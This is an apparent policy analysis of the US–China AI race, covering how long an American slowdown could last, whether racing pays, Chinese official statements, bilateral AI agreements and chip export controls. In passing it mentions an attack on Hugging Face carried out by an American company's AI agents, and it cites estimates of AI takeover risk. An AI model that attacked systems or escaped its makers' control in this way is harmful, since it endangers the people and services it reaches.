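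The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that Chinese developers would work at about half their present speed if they had nothing new to copy. At their present speed, they would close a six-month gap in six months, but the group expects them to take about a year without new work to copy.

The same reasoning shows how long a national slowdown could last. Let *L* be the lead, in months of full-speed progress, and let *i* be the share of its present speed that China could keep up alone. Suppose that both countries now advance equally fast, and that the rest of China's speed rises and falls with America's. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, China advances at

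*i* + (1 − *i*)*s*,

which closes the gap at a rate of *i*(1 − *s*). China therefore catches up after *L*/[*i*(1 − *s*)] months. American companies give up 1 − *s* months of progress in each of those months, so the total delay is

*L*/*i*.

With a six-month lead and *i* at one-half, the United States could halt for 12 months before China caught up. It could instead work at half speed for 24 months, which would also delay the frontier by 12 months. A gentler slowdown can last longer but does not delay the frontier any more in total. The table shows the delay for other values.

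| American lead | China keeps its full speed | China falls to two-thirds | China falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 27 months | 36 months |

These figures are probably somewhat generous, because China would not slow down immediately. Its developers could still learn from the latest American models and papers for several months. They might also spend more on their own research if they saw a chance to take the lead.

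Theft could erase any lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights reaches the leader's level in one step. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could obtain it almost immediately. Slowing down could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most, provided companies use the time to improve security.

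### What a year would be worth

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how much time safety needs than about the size of the lead. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In September, he had argued that coordinated pacing could provide the extra year or two he wanted without giving up the American lead. According to the table, the lead he estimates would allow a delay of 6 to 12 months if China continues at full speed, and 12 to 24 months if it slows to half speed. The extra year or two fits within the lead only if China depends heavily on copying.

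Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, rather than one or two, even if AI speeds up the safety research. No estimate of the American lead is that long, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he makes it the third of three steps and doubts how much is possible.

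Nobody knows how long alignment research will take. If Amodei is right about the year or two, the United States can do most of the work alone. If Lifland is right, a national slowdown mainly gains time for diplomacy. In either case it makes sense to start talks early, because a treaty would take time to write and the American lead would be shrinking meanwhile.

The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that Amodei's own proposals would use up only part of the lead.

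| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Wait of 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. They assume the wait applies to every small improvement, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it begins in January 2027. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months is still shorter than most of those in the previous table, so the China objection is weak against a waiting period of this length. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that is a little low.

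The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China began to overtake it, but the United States would first have to notice. If Chinese companies keep new capabilities secret for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guesses companies typically do, a six-month lead could disappear before anyone in Washington saw it shrinking. To rely on speeding up again, the government would need good intelligence about Chinese companies' internal models, and because a new training run takes months, it would have to act before the whole lead was gone.

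### Whether racing serves a country's own interest

The 2025 academic paper *Against racing to AGI* argues that a powerful state has no selfish reason to race, because racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leaves too little time for safety research. Winning may also be worth less than supporters of racing expect, since the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

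A simple comparison shows what a government has to believe to reject this. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first by *p* and the total chance of catastrophe by *d*. Let *w* be the harm of a rival's victory, as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile, roughly, only if

*p* × *w* > *d*.

For example, if racing raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and a rival's victory is a third as bad as a catastrophe, racing makes sense only if it adds less than 10 points to the risk. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which regulation lowers the risk of a takeover from 75% to 40%, so racing adds 35 points. A 30-point gain in the chance of winning would then justify racing only if a Chinese victory were worse than a takeover. Someone who thinks racing adds one point of risk would conclude from the same formula that racing makes sense.

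The risk *d* also has to include accidents in the rival's laboratories. If China would build the same dangerous system a few months later and just as carelessly, an American slowdown barely lowers the total risk. This is the best argument against slowing down alone, and the AI Futures Project partly accepts it, acknowledging that a national policy cannot control what countries behind the leader do. Cooperation would lower the risk in both countries, but both governments have to agree to it. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for trying to negotiate than for slowing down alone after negotiations have failed.

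The value of winning is just as uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. One answer to the second question is Katzke and Futerman's warning that such a race could provoke a war.

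These questions pass over a middle case, in which AI becomes good enough at hacking to do enormous damage long before it could escape its makers' control or decide a war. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, relies on this case when he says that Chinese models are already behind AI attacks and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The attack on Hugging Face, however, came from an American company's agents. A lead does help defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker's models can exploit them. But they only need to stay far enough ahead to make the repairs, and developing AI at full speed adds little if the extra months go into new models instead.

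### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese leaders often say that people must stay in control of AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to always keep AI development under human control, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to the official account in the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he repeated the point in November when he called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks.

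China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials suggested basing in Shanghai. In November 2025 Xi promoted it as a body that could set rules and make AI a public good, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has opposed regulating AI through international bodies.

None of these statements includes an offer to slow the development of frontier models. Human control can mean a pause until monitoring improves, but it can also mean having an officer approve a missile launch. The statements show that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss the danger in public, but not what China would give up to reduce it.

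Chinese officials reacted sharply to Amodei's September essay, which called both for cooperation and for keeping China behind. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. A Global Times editorial called the essay an attempt at containment. A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. KPBS reported all three reactions.

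Scholars in China have been more specific. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Amodei proposes something close to this, and a country that expects to stay behind under a deal has less reason to sign it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the two governments to share experience on matters such as youth employment. He thought discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

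### What governments have agreed and where they wrote it down

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

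At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI communication channel. The White House promised regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too.

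The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly, according to the Voice of America report *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent wanted the next talks to settle how each side would warn the other about safety problems and how they might share ways of testing advanced systems. Shared tests would help with a later agreement, because two governments that measure models differently would struggle to agree on a capability cap.

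Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would first have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a person must do to count as involved.

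Frudd reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that, on the day he met Xi, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. These remarks are compatible if Trump would accept a deal between two governments but not a new international body. His opposition to "globalist regulation" would rule out the organisation that Xi proposed.

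Britain is seeking a wider international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

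| Step | In writing? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, from both sides | Any means of checking |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Yes, from both sides | Commitments on frontier models |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, from both sides | Not operating by mid-November |
| Human role in military AI, November 2026 | No | Definitions and any means of checking |
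| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | British proposal only | Agreement by other countries |

Nothing in the table limits how capable a model may be or how fast companies may develop one. The independent checks in Burnham's proposal come closest to the inspections a cap would need. A compact among G20 members would include many countries that buy AI but do not build frontier models, and they could put pressure on the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. But those two could sign broad principles and keep racing.

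An incident channel could still help slow a race. If a Chinese company had an incident like the Hugging Face attack and its government reported it, American officials would learn that China faced the same danger. In an assurance game, evidence that a rival also fears an accident makes restraint less risky. But a government will report incidents only if it expects the other side not to exploit them.

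### How chip controls affect a slowdown and a deal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Export controls had already kept these companies from buying the best chips, but the companies could still rent them in data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for such chips. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

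Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If companies do not want the chips they are allowed to buy, the limit on renting better ones may hurt them more than the limit on sales.

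The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its present speed, and American companies could also work at half speed without losing ground to it. This is one company's expectation, and Moonshot may find other chips or better methods, but the example shows how a chip control could make it easier for the United States to slow down.

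Amodei therefore wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills before Congress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, add that extending the American lead would strengthen the US in negotiations as well as allow more time to manage risks. In its policy paper, Anthropic likewise expects a long lead to make cooperation with China on safety more likely.

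That last claim is the weakest part of the case. A country with a comfortable lead may want a deal less than one that is behind. Similarly, Kokotajlo said of Plan A that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up. Trump's position fits this pattern. He says that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States is well ahead, and he refuses to slow down.

Controls can also harden the other side's position. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States should take concrete steps to undo such measures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. Yet the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the talks mentioned chips. So far the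 controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, but the talks have not required a major concession from either.

Over a longer period, controls may make an agreement harder to check. American officials can trace an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre through sales records, and its owner can cut off a customer. They have much less information about a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre. Trump acknowledges that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. The controls would then have slowed Chinese progress for several years but left inspectors with a chip supply that is harder to trace. That tradeoff is good if the dangerous period comes within those years, but worse if it comes later.

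Whether export controls work as a bargaining tool depends on what China could do to have them lifted. CNA reports that Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Because that schedule depends on the chips' age, China would not get them sooner by accepting inspectors or limiting its training runs. Washington could instead follow Stafford and Trager's model and supply chips, housed in data centres that both governments can inspect, for as long as China kept its side of a deal.
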